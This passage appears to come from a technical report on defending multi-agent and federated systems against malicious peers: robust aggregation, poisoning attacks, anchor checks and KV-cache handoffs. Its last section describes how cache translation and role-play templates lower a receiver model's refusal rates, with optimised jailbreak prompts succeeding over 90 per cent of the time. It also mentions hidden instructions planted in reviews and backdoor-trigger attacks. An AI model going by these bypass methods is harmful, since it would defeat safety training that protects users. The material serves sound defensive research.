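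The **geometric median** treats each vector as a whole. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the messages, Σᵢ‖v − xᵢ‖. Because the distances aren't squared, a message a thousand units away pulls v no harder than one nearby. The rule needs an honest majority (n ≥ 2f + 1), and according to *SpectralKrum* (2025), its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of coordinates grows.

**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the messages unchanged. It gives each message a score,

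score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 messages nearest to xᵢ

and picks the lowest. It ignores the more distant messages because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send a vector far away, which drags the average towards it, and the other would send that average and win. Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. It also needs honest messages that are independent draws from one distribution with little spread. With five peers and one attacker, the typical distance of honest messages from their true average has to be less than about 24 per cent of that average's length. Krum's choice then points, on average, in broadly the right direction.

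Krum can miss a large change to one coordinate when vectors have many coordinates. Suppose two honest messages differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates, so they are 10 units apart. An attacker who changes a single coordinate by 5 raises that distance only to √(100 + 25), or 11.2, although the change is 500 times the usual difference. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced **Bulyan** to prevent this. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f messages, then averages, in each coordinate, the n − 4f values closest to the median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, which means seven peers to withstand one attacker.

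### Attacks that stay within honest variation

How well any of these rules works depends on how much the honest messages differ. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, use a common way of stating this. If x̄ is the average of the honest messages and R is the combined result, a robust rule guarantees

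‖R − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest messages)

The constant κ depends on the rule and on the share of bad peers. The right-hand side is close to zero when honest messages are nearly identical, so an attacker can achieve very little, but the guarantee allows a large error when those messages vary a lot.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can exploit this room. Earlier defences relied on the assumption that an attacker would have to send extreme values. Here, the malicious clients all shift many parameters by a small amount, so that a few honest clients look more extreme than the malicious ones. The attackers can estimate how large a shift to make using only their own data. The attack worked against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. With 20 per cent of the clients corrupt, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs,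 by 50 per cent.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead optimised the malicious updates to push the model away from the direction it would otherwise have moved in. Under Krum, the attack raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 11 to 75 per cent. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because, as Fang and colleagues note, results like those of Yin and colleagues leave out constants, and a constant of 100 matters a great deal in practice.

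Even a result inside the honest range can be harmful. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, a value an honest client sent, but it moves the model in the wrong direction. Krum can also select the attacker's update, as it did in 26 of 40 steps in a ten-agent test in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018).

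Recent evaluations are also discouraging. *SpectralKrum* reports average accuracy of only 26 to 28 per cent for Krum across a range of attacks, worse than for the simpler median. *LiBRA* (October 2026) found that the median and trimmed mean held up in 5 of 11 test configurations. Neither resisted attacks that train a model to misclassify any image containing a small pattern of pixels. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) got past eight defences using attackers who never communicated with each other and whose updates stayed within the range of honest ones.

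Much of this harm builds up from many small pushes over rounds of training, whereas a latent message usually acts once. Small shifts might therefore be less dangerous to an agent, though Brito and Baquero's optimised caches did serious damage in a single handoff while being no larger than honest ones.

*ProDiGy* (2025) notes that severe differences between honest clients' data can resemble an attack and degrade the model even without an attacker. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum as relying heavily on clients having similar data. However, the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports that some hidden-trigger attacks also become weaker as clients' data diverge. Telling attackers from unusual clients remains hard enough that *LEAN*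 (November 2026), which covers fine-tuning with varied clients, avoids the problem by assuming that everyone is honest.

### Losing the honest specialist

For example, suppose five peers each send a message of two numbers. Three honest peers have read similar material and send (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). An honest specialist with unique evidence sends (3, 3), and an attacker sends (0.3, 0.3).

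With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum adds up the squared distances to the two nearest messages:

- (0, 0): 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08
- (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2): 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 each
- the attacker: 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20
- the specialist: 14.58 + 16.84 = 31.42

Krum selects (0, 0). The specialist's score is more than 150 times the attacker's, so any rule based on these distances would reject the specialist before the attacker. The table compares the five rules with plain averaging. The average of the four honest messages is (0.8, 0.8).

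| Rule | Peers needed to withstand one bad peer | Peers needed for two | Result here | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No number is enough | No number is enough | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.14 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | 5 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 5 | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.90 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 5 | (0.16, 0.16) | 0.91 |
| Krum | 5 | 7 | (0, 0) | 1.13 |
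| Bulyan | 7 | 11 | Too few peers | – |

Plain averaging comes closest, but only because this attacker was restrained. An attacker who sent (300, 300) would ruin the average without changing the median or geometric median. The trimmed mean would rise to (1.07, 1.07), because it would drop the attacker's values instead of the specialist's. But against the restrained attacker, the robust rules remove nearly all trace of the specialist, and they would do the same with no attacker at all. Even the honest average isn't what the retailer wants, because it gives the one message about missed payments only a quarter of the weight when that message should settle the matter.

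None of these results violates a guarantee. For the median, κ is about 7.1, and the guarantee allows an error of up to 4.8, more than the specialist's distance from the honest average. With only the other four peers, the limit would be 0.4. Krum's condition on the spread of honest messages is not met, because their typical distance from the average is 1.8, which is greater than the average's length of 1.1.

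An attacker could make this problem worse without sending anything unusual. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update, giving it extra weight at the others' expense. No filter can identify the copies by their content. In the retailer's case, a compromised web agent might repeat the sales agent's optimistic view, which would make the credit agent look even more isolated.

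Federated learning has methods that partly address differences between honest participants, but they don't preserve the specialist's evidence. Bucketing averages the messages in small random groups before applying a robust rule, which makes the inputs more alike. Wang, Sheng and colleagues point out that groups of two can halve the share of attackers a rule withstands, from 50 to 25 per cent, because each attacker may corrupt a different group. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each message with the average of itself and its closest neighbours. With groups of four, it would move the specialist in the example to (0.88, 0.88) and everyone else to (0.13, 0.13). This reduces disagreement by diluting the specialist's evidence. Krum and the median would then both return (0.13, 0.13), discarding what is left of that evidence.

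Wang, Sheng and colleagues' own rule averages the messages within a certain radius and ignores the rest. If the true spread of the honest messages were known, the radius would be about 3.6 here, and the rule would keep the specialist's message. It would also keep an attacker's message equally far out in another direction, because it selects messages only by distance.

### How often one specialist matters

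Leaving out one particular specialist turned 10 of the 21 correct answers in Brito and Baquero's test into wrong ones. With text messages, it turned 7 of 16 correct answers into wrong ones, a similar share. This dependence on one specialist therefore seems to come mainly from splitting up the evidence, and switching back to text wouldn't remove it.

These figures need some care because each question had about four specialists, giving about four chances for a removal to change the answer. A few of the changes may be accidents of how the model responds to a different input. Brito and Baquero's size check also discarded one attacked specialist per question without lowering overall accuracy, but that specialist was just the last on the list. Krum or a median would discount the most unusual message, which is more likely to contain evidence nobody else has. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

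### Why the rules don't fit caches

Agents' messages would be hard to combine this way even if honest peers agreed more. The rules take one vector of the same length from each peer and return a single vector. The coordinator instead joins the caches end to end and attends to all the entries together, so there is no average that a median could replace.

Comparing the caches entry by entry wouldn't help, since the tenth entry represents a different word in each cache. Even if two agents read the same sentence, its keys differ when it appears at different positions. The credit agent's cache also contains translation errors, which make it differ more from the rest even when the agent is honest.

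Combining entries can also create a message that nobody sent. Suppose three peers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which loses the nonzero entry in each message. A median or average of keys and values might match no text that the coordinator's model could have read, and the model's response would be hard to predict. Krum avoids this by returning one of the messages it received, but it discards the rest. Mixtures can still be useful. CIPHER agents communicate with averaged embeddings, but each average comes from one model's predictions for a single next word.

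The retailer also has only four peers, too few for Krum or Bulyan to guarantee protection against even one attacker. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which studied a system with four clients, shows that having so few also leaves fewer distinct rules to choose from. With four values, the median is the same as a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end, because both average the middle two.

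It might be possible to apply a robust rule inside the attention calculation. The attention formula can be rewritten as

output = W₁o₁ + W₂o₂ + W₃o₃ + W₄o₄

where oₖ is the output the coordinator would get from peer k's entries alone, and Wₖ is the share of attention that those entries receive. The four outputs have the same length and use the coordinator's own coordinates, however long each cache is. The coordinator could therefore take their median, or cap each Wₖ so that no peer dominates. This is an inference from the formula, and no published work appears to have tested it. It would have to happen in every head at every layer. When the question is about debts, the credit agent's output should also be the unusual one and should receive most of the attention, so either change could suppress the right answer.

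### Redundant peers

The rules would probably work much better if several peers ran the same model on the same input. If the retailer ran three copies of the contract agent on separate machines, their caches would have the same entries in the same positions, and honest copies would differ only through rounding. For a median of three with one bad copy, κ is 16, so the result can't be further from the honest average than four times the honest spread. If honest copies typically differ from their average by 1 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent. This too is an inference, since nobody seems to have tried it with latent messages. A carefully chosen change of 4 per cent might still do harm.

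When the copies can reproduce each other's results to the last bit, as Cankaya showed is often possible, the retailer wouldn't need a median. Each copy could send a digest of its cache, and the coordinator could fetch one cache whose digest at least two copies sent. This would triple the computation but hardly increase the data sent. Two copies could reveal a disagreement but not show which copy was wrong. Wordless reasoning could make matching harder, as it does for recomputation.

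Redundant copies protect against a compromised machine or a cache that someone altered later, but not against a hostile web page, because all three copies would read the same page and agree. The retailer also can't make copies of the credit agent without access to the company's records.

### Combining answers instead of caches

The coordinator could instead answer the question once from each cache and combine the four answers. This avoids most of the difficulties with caches. Answers are in words, so coordinates and positions no longer matter, and a malicious entry can take over attention in only one of the four runs.

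*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that communicate in text. In DecentLLMs, several worker agents answer the same question independently. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the best result. Robust aggregation suits this task well because each message contains only five numbers that mean the same thing to everyone, and honest evaluators are judging the same answer.

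On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, while two systems that vote on a leader's proposal got 64 and 50. These two scores come from a simulation that assumed the leader's answer would be middling, so the size of the gap partly reflects that assumption.

In a separate test, Jo added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven. This matches the theory fairly well, but the test used only one question, and the malicious answer contained advertisements and altered numbers that honest evaluators could easily spot. Scoring was imperfect even when most evaluators were honest. In one example, they ranked a wrong answer fourth and a right one sixth. Agreeing on the scores also took about 221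 seconds, far longer than the fraction of a second that the retailer saves by sending caches.

The approach works only if every worker can answer the whole question. The retailer's specialists can't, because each has read only part of the evidence. The contract, sales and web agents may all have good reason to recommend signing, and they would then outvote the credit agent three to one, even with no attacker.

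Brito and Baquero's results suggest that this loss is large. When their specialists answered independently and took a majority vote, they got 18.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 33.8 per cent when the coordinator read all the caches together. The average specialist working alone got 20.2 per cent, slightly better than the vote. Voting was much quicker, at an estimated 0.54 seconds instead of 2.38, but that doesn't make up for the lower accuracy.

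As a compromise, the coordinator could answer from small groups of caches and then take a vote among the groups, but this can't separate the specialist from the attacker either. If the coordinator tries every group of k peers out of n, each peer is in k/n of the groups. With four peers, that is half of the pairs and three quarters of the groups of three. To keep most groups free of one attacker, k has to be less than n/2, but then most groups also lack the credit agent's evidence of missed payments.

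The retailer could use these repeated runs as a warning instead of a vote. If the recommendation changes when the coordinator leaves out one cache, the decision depends on a single peer, and an employee could look into that peer before anyone signs. This would take four extra runs of the coordinator. It would also flag an honest specialist whenever its evidence is decisive, which was the case for about half of the correct answers in Brito and Baquero's test.

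The retailer could instead replace the majority vote with a veto and sign only if no cache leads to a recommendation against the contract. The other three agents then couldn't outvote the credit agent when it warns against signing, although any one of them could block a good contract. A veto also can't help if the credit agent hides the missed payments, because no rule can recover evidence that none of the messages contains. To get that evidence, the retailer would need a second credit company with its own records. The retailer could then see if the two disagreed, and adding a third company would let an honest majority outvote one that lied.

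## Checking a peer's message against the receiver's own evidence

Robust aggregation compares each peer with the majority, so it fails when most peers are malicious and may discard an honest peer that disagrees with the rest. A receiver doesn't need to rely on the majority if it has an anchor, which is trusted evidence of its own that it can compare with each message. An anchor helps only with the parts of a message that it covers.

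### A small clean dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the federated server an anchor. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. Google, for instance, has had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction. This training gives the server a reference update, Δ₀. Each client's update Δᵢ receives a trust score, which is its cosine similarity to the reference, with negative values set to zero:

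sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀))

The server then rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

combined update = Σᵢ sᵢ (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δᵢ‖) Δᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ

For example, suppose the reference update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and four clients take part:

| Client | Sends | Cosine with reference | Trust score | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
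| Honest client B | (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| Crude attacker | (−300, −400) | −1.00 | 0 | Nothing |
| Careful attacker | (50, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

Plain averaging gives (−61.5, −98), almost the opposite of the right direction. FLTrust gives (2.9, 2.9), compared with (2.2, 3.9) from the two honest clients alone. The careful attacker can tilt the result but can't reverse it, because every update with a nonzero score points at least partly in the direction of Δ₀. Their weighted average therefore does too, even if most clients are malicious. If all the scores are zero, the server in *Federated Art Chase* applies its own update instead.

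In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the model had to recognise handwritten digits. An attack designed for the median raised that rule's error rate from 6 to 43 per cent, while FLTrust's was 6 per cent under the same attack. Under an attack designed for FLTrust, it was still about as accurate across six datasets as plain averaging was without an attack, even when 40 to 60 per cent of clients were malicious. The clients' updates still improved the model a lot. A server that trained only on its 100 clean examples got 21 per cent of the digits wrong, compared with 5 per cent when it also used the updates.

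The server's clean data has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues' proof holds for any number of malicious clients, but assumes that the clean examples and the honest clients' examples come from the same source. When Cao and colleagues drew 80 per cent of the clean examples from one of ten classes of photograph, the error rate was 90 per cent even without an attacker, which is no better than guessing. The server was giving honest clients low scores for what they had learned from classes that its own data barely covered.

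### Vehicles that share what they see

FLTrust's server can do a small version of its clients' work because they all train the same model for the same task. A receiver of latent messages can do the same only if it shares some of its peers' evidence, as connected vehicles often do. In collaborative perception, each vehicle's neural network turns its laser scans into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the street from above, and sends the map to nearby vehicles. The receiver shifts each grid to match its own position, merges it with its own features and detects objects in the result. Feature maps are effectively latent messages, and researchers have studied attacks on them since at least 2021. They are easier to compare than caches because the same cell in two aligned grids describes the same patch of road.

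In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), Tu, Wang and colleagues had one vehicle make small, optimised changes to its features. The table shows the receiver's average precision, an object-detection score that reaches 100 when every detection is correct and no object is missed.

| Vehicles, including receiver and attacker | No attack, features merged by mean | Attack, merged by mean | Attack, merged by median |
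|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Random noise of the same size had no effect, much as Brito and Baquero later found for caches. Adding honest vehicles weakened the attack, and using the median weakened it further, although with six vehicles and no attack the median lowered precision from 92.9 to 90.8. Retraining the receiver on attacked messages worked best. With four vehicles, a model trained against one attacker restored precision to 90.0 against one attacker but scored only 75.3 against three.

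Retraining also requires the defender to know what kind of attack to expect. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Among Us* that a model trained against one attack method scored 75.6 against that method and 43.2 against another. They therefore proposed ROBOSAC, which checks peers' messages against the vehicle's own view and needs no examples of attacks.

### Sampling peers until the results agree

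ROBOSAC first detects objects using only the vehicle's own sensors. It then picks a random group of s teammates, merges their features with the vehicle's own and detects objects again. If the two sets of detections are similar enough, the vehicle uses the merged result. Otherwise ROBOSAC picks another group. If no group passes within the allowed number of tries, the vehicle relies on its own sensors.

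The number of draws needed depends on the share of attackers, η. A randomly chosen teammate is honest with probability 1 − η, so a group of s teammates is entirely honest with probability of about (1 − η)ˢ. The chance that N draws all include an attacker is

[1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

To find an honest group with probability p, the vehicle needs this to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)ˢ)

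If a fifth of teammates are malicious, a random draw of three is all honest with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. A 99 per cent chance of at least one all-honest draw requires 7 draws (4.61/0.717 = 6.4, rounded up).

This formula overestimates the chance of drawing an honest group from a small team, because it assumes that each pick is independent. If one of five teammates is malicious, only one of the five possible groups of four is entirely honest, so the chance per draw is 20 per cent, not the 41 per cent the formula gives. With n teammates, of whom h are honest, the exact chance is C(h, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of possible groups of s teammates chosen from n.

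| Attackers among five teammates | Honest teammates wanted | Draws by the formula | Draws actually needed for 99% | Success rate with the formula's number of draws, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 44 | 86% |

The exact calculation predicts 87 and 86 per cent for the last two rows, close to what Li and colleagues measured. A receiver with so few peers would do better to try each possible group once. The retailer's coordinator, for example, has only four possible groups of three specialists.

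With one attacker among five teammates, undefended cooperation gave a precision of 39.7, much worse than the 63.5 the vehicle achieved by ignoring all its teammates. ROBOSAC with up to seven draws scored 77.3, close to the 78.0 achieved with three teammates known to be honest. Each merged detection took 27 milliseconds, so the vehicle had time for about seven draws between scans. The coordinator would have to generate another answer for each draw.

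Later methods try to search more efficiently. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) splits the teammates into two halves and compares each half's merged result with the vehicle's own view. The vehicle accepts a half that agrees and splits a half that doesn't. With eight teammates and one attacker, this takes six comparisons, and the vehicle needn't know the share of attackers beforehand. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by also adjusting the threshold for agreement as conditions change. *CP-Guard+* (2025) instead trains a detector to inspect the features themselves. Hu and colleagues object that such a detector needs examples of malicious features, which are hard to collect, and may miss new kinds of attack.

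### Attacks outside the receiver's view

Li and colleagues acknowledged that ROBOSAC assumes an attack will visibly change the detections, and wrote in 2023 that they knew of no attack subtle enough to avoid doing so. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) now presents one. It exploits what they call verification asymmetry, meaning that a vehicle gains most from messages about places it can't see, which are also the messages it is least able to check. The attacker stays consistent with the receiver's own view where that view is good and concentrates its changes elsewhere.

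On a simulated dataset, the attack cut precision from 91 to 53. Precision stayed at 53 with ROBOSAC, which accepted the attacker every time. On two other datasets, ROBOSAC accepted the attacker in 96 and 99 per cent of cases, although it had always rejected three older attacks. With a different method of merging features, ROBOSAC lowered precision under attack from 62 to 46, probably because it dropped honest vehicles and kept the malicious one. Versions of the attack that needed no access to the receiver's model did less damage, but ROBOSAC still accepted the attacker at least 94 per cent of the time. In Tu and colleagues' tests five years earlier, attackers without that access achieved almost nothing unless they could intercept the victim's messages.

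Lin and colleagues also propose a defence, STTrust, which adds a second check, for consistency over time. Real cars move smoothly, whereas false ones may appear suddenly or jump, so the vehicle compares each message with the same sender's message from a moment earlier. It keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every sender. A new sender needs five good observations in a row before the vehicle uses its messages. After that, a mild inconsistency lowers the score by 0.1 and a severe one by 0.5, and the vehicle ignores any sender whose score is below 0.8.

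STTrust raised precision under the strongest attack from 53 to 88, close to the 89 that perfectly removing the attacker would have given. It did less well on a second simulated dataset, raising precision from 56 to 77 out of a possible 83. On recordings from real roads it recovered all the lost precision, but those involve only two vehicles, so the defence only had to ignore the other one. The receiver did about as well alone (55) as with an honest partner (53). The attacks in these tests were designed to match the receiver's view of a single moment. An attack that also kept its false objects moving smoothly would be harder to catch.

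Attackers can also falsify data about areas the receiver can see, if the resulting conflict stays below the threshold for disagreement. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a defence that tolerates conflicts of up to about 2.7 square metres, and an attack that slightly shifts the apparent positions of nearby cars. The paper argues that such shifts are more dangerous than attacks on blind spots, and its example of a blind-spot attack causes errors only more than 20 metres away. The areas a vehicle can't check are often too distant to matter immediately, but the retailer can't check the credit agent's records even though they are decisive.

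### Agents that judge their neighbours' answers

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus, a method for agents that exchange answers as text, in which each agent uses its own judgement to filter its neighbours' answers. Each agent answers the question, then has its own model score that answer and every neighbour's from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. F is the number of bad neighbours it expects. The agent then revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats.

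Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If F is 1, it discards only the answer it scored 0.2. If it had scored its own answer 0.1, it would have discarded nothing. The agent ignores the sender's stated confidence, so a malicious sender gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

The researchers compared Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on stated confidence. They used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that sent a weak model's answers and always claimed full confidence. On 500 maths problems, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68 to 72 per cent over six rounds under Self-Anchored Consensus, and the weak agents' rose from 42 to 55 per cent. Under CP-WBFT, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 68 to 47 per cent. On harder competition problems, their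 accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero under CP-WBFT and from 74 to 67 per cent under Self-Anchored Consensus.

In another test, four agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol faced three attackers. Self-Anchored Consensus kept the strong agents' accuracy at 93 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for CP-WBFT. But these agents had solved every problem before they exchanged messages, so communication could only lower their accuracy. With seven agents and six rounds, Self-Anchored Consensus also requires 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls, instead of 7 without communication.

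Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of attacker, which didn't design its answers to get high scores from the agents evaluating them.

### When the receiver lacks the information

These anchors work better the more evidence the receiver shares with its peer. A maths problem contains everything needed to check an answer, so an agent can judge its neighbour's work even if it couldn't have found the solution itself. Two vehicles on one street share part of their evidence. The coordinator and the credit agent share almost none, which is why the retailer consults the credit company.

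Suppose the coordinator uses Self-Anchored Consensus on text summaries. The contract looks fair, sales are growing and the reviews are good, so it scores its own recommendation to sign at 0.8. It scores the credit agent's warning at 0.3 because the warning contradicts this evidence, and then discards it. If the credit agent had falsely reported that the supplier paid every loan on time, the report would have fit the other evidence and scored well.

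ROBOSAC's test would fail in the same way, because it treats a large change in the recommendation as a sign of attack. A coordinator that rejected every cache that changed its answer would have rejected the decisive specialist on about half of the questions that Brito and Baquero's system got right. A looser threshold would admit the specialist, but it would also admit any attacker whose cache changed the answer by the same amount.

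The approach suits Cache-to-Cache much better, because both of its models read the same text. The receiver could answer once from its own cache and once with the other model's correction, and keep its own answer if the two differed too much. This would lose some of the benefit of consulting a better model, but whenever the receiver rejected a message, it would do no worse than under native inference. Nobody appears to have tested this against an attacker.

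### Partial anchors

The retailer can still check some of what the credit agent sends. Its own accounts may show whether the supplier delivered past orders on time, and public filings may list some of the supplier's debts. The coordinator could use only the credit agent's cache to answer questions about these facts, then compare the answers with the records.

Suppose a credit report contains ten facts and the retailer can check two. If the company falsifies one fact without knowing which two the retailer can check, the chance of catching it is 20 per cent. If the company can guess which two, it can falsify one of the others, and the chance falls close to zero. Lin and colleagues exploited the same asymmetry. The company can easily guess that the retailer can check public filings, so a correct answer about a public debt is weak evidence that the private records are accurate.

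The retailer could also test the credit agent by asking about companies whose debts it already knows and mixing these requests with real ones. This idea is inferred from FLTrust's use of a clean dataset, and researchers have not tested it on latent messages. If a random tenth of the credit agent's reports were falsified, 20 test questions would catch at least one false report with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. The questions would reveal nothing if the agent lied only about this supplier.

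The tests have to look like ordinary requests, or a dishonest agent could answer them truthfully and lie elsewhere. They also have to cover the cases that matter. A retailer that knows mostly about healthy companies couldn't test how the agent reports missed payments. A server whose clean examples nearly all come from one class would have the same problem.

Test questions are more useful for finding accidental faults than deliberate attacks, because accidental faults don't adapt to the tests. If the translator tends to lose dates or amounts, the coordinator will get those details wrong in test reports too. The retailer could then ask for those details in text.

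Checking a peer's messages over time is less useful to the retailer than to a vehicle, which receives several messages a second about the same street. The retailer may ask about a supplier only once, and it could take months to learn whether a report was true. The retailer can still keep a record for each peer and lower its trust after a false report, as STTrust does. But an attacker could give accurate reports for years and lie only when a contract was valuable enough.

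## Keeping safety behaviour when another model has read the input

A handoff can weaken a receiver's safety behaviour even when every peer is honest and nobody alters a cache. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and, increasingly, to ignore instructions planted in documents. Both behaviours depend partly on the keys and values a model computes when it encodes its input during prefill. After a handoff, the receiver generates its answer from keys and values that another model computed and that its own safety training did not shape.

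For example, if the retailer's web agent reads a hostile product review containing a hidden instruction, whether the coordinator obeys that instruction may depend more on the web agent's training than on the coordinator's own.

### Why refusals depend on the cache

Some of the evidence comes from research on saving memory. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used encoders that compress a user's whole request into a shorter series of vectors. The vectors kept enough of the meaning to reconstruct the text. But Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, fell from 84.0 per cent to 47.5 per cent when it received them in compressed form.

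Nguyen and Lin then looked for the cause in two other models. They built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on how far a model's hidden states lie along a single direction. Requests that the models normally refused scored high along this direction, but the scores turned negative after compression. When the researchers added a refusal signal to the compressed vectors, refusals returned to nearly their usual level, which showed that the models could still refuse but the compressed input no longer triggered refusal.

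Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested more directly what a cache carries. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had each original model answer from its fine-tuned version's cache and each fine-tuned version answer from the original's. Habits such as replying in German or refusing every request moved with the cache, while skills such as extracting records in a set format mostly stayed with the weights. This would explain how a receiver can do well on capability tests after losing its safety behaviour. However, models relied less on their own caches when they had been trained more heavily, so the split may be less clean in commercial models.

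A cache can also improve the receiver's behaviour. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) asked a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to look up a value in a list and return only that value. The model restated the question instead and scored zero. When it worked from the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the instruction-trained version of the same model, it scored 91 per cent on inputs of about 2,000 tokens.

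Translation adds another risk, because a regression minimises the total error over all directions and loses little by getting a weak one wrong. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe a similar problem when operators round cached numbers to save memory. If noise affects every direction equally, the ratio of signal to noise in the directions that control refusal is

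ratio in refusal directions = α × ratio overall

where α is the average strength of the signal in those directions divided by its average strength in all directions. If α is 0.01, a signal 100 times stronger than the noise overall is only as strong as the noise where refusals are concerned. In their tests, storing Mistral-7B's cache at 4 bits per number removed 15.2 per cent of its refusals, while perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, got only 3 per cent worse. Translation errors aren't evenly spread noise, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that a direction for harmfulness also appears in cached keys, which means that a translator does have such a signal to lose.

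### What translation does to refusals

Baser and colleagues measured the effect in 24 settings. They took one sender and one receiver from each of three model families and connected each pair with four types of translator: ridge regression, a small neural network, the linear maps from *CacheBridge* (2026), and the trained network from *Swarm Telepathy*. They fitted each translator once on web text, the usual choice, and once on chat conversations. The sender read the whole prompt except its last token, and the receiver wrote the answer from the translated cache.

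The table shows how many of 240 HarmBench requests the receiver answered when it read them itself, and how many percentage points the handoff added or removed across the eight translators. In the last column, the sender is a public copy of the same model with its refusals removed.

| Sender → receiver | Answered natively | Change with ordinary sender | Change with sender that doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
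| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → 3.1 8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

With an ordinary sender, harmful answers rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings. In seven of those, the receiver also answered significantly more harmful requests than the sender did on its own, so the smaller sender's lower refusal rate can't be the only cause. Four of the Llama translators made the receiver safer, but only two still did when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely word.

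A sender without refusals raised the rate in all 24 settings. On its own, Qwen3 32B refused 187 requests that one such sender would answer. After the handoff, it answered 123 of them.

A routine capability test would be unlikely to reveal this. With that sender and the default ridge translator, Qwen3 32B scored 69.4 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 76.8 per cent on GSM8K's maths problems. With an ordinary sender it scored 71.2 and 79.2 per cent. Both pairs of scores are well below its native 79.2 and 92.0 per cent, but an operator who already accepts some loss of accuracy from translation would notice little unusual. The translators that lost the most accuracy also did not cause the most harm. With an ordinary sender, the correlation between lost maths accuracy and added harmful answers was −0.40.

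People who can only type requests can also get more harmful answers when another model has read the input. When Baser and colleagues wrapped the requests in a published role-play template, Qwen3 32B answered 26.4 per cent of them when it read them itself and 54.7 per cent through the default ridge translator. Even without a template, passing a session back and forth between two models raised harmful answers in 16 of the 24 settings. When the attacker knew the weights of both models and the translator, optimised prompts sent through one translator succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against every receiver, whereas the same method succeeded at most 65 per cent of the time against a receiver that read the prompt itself.

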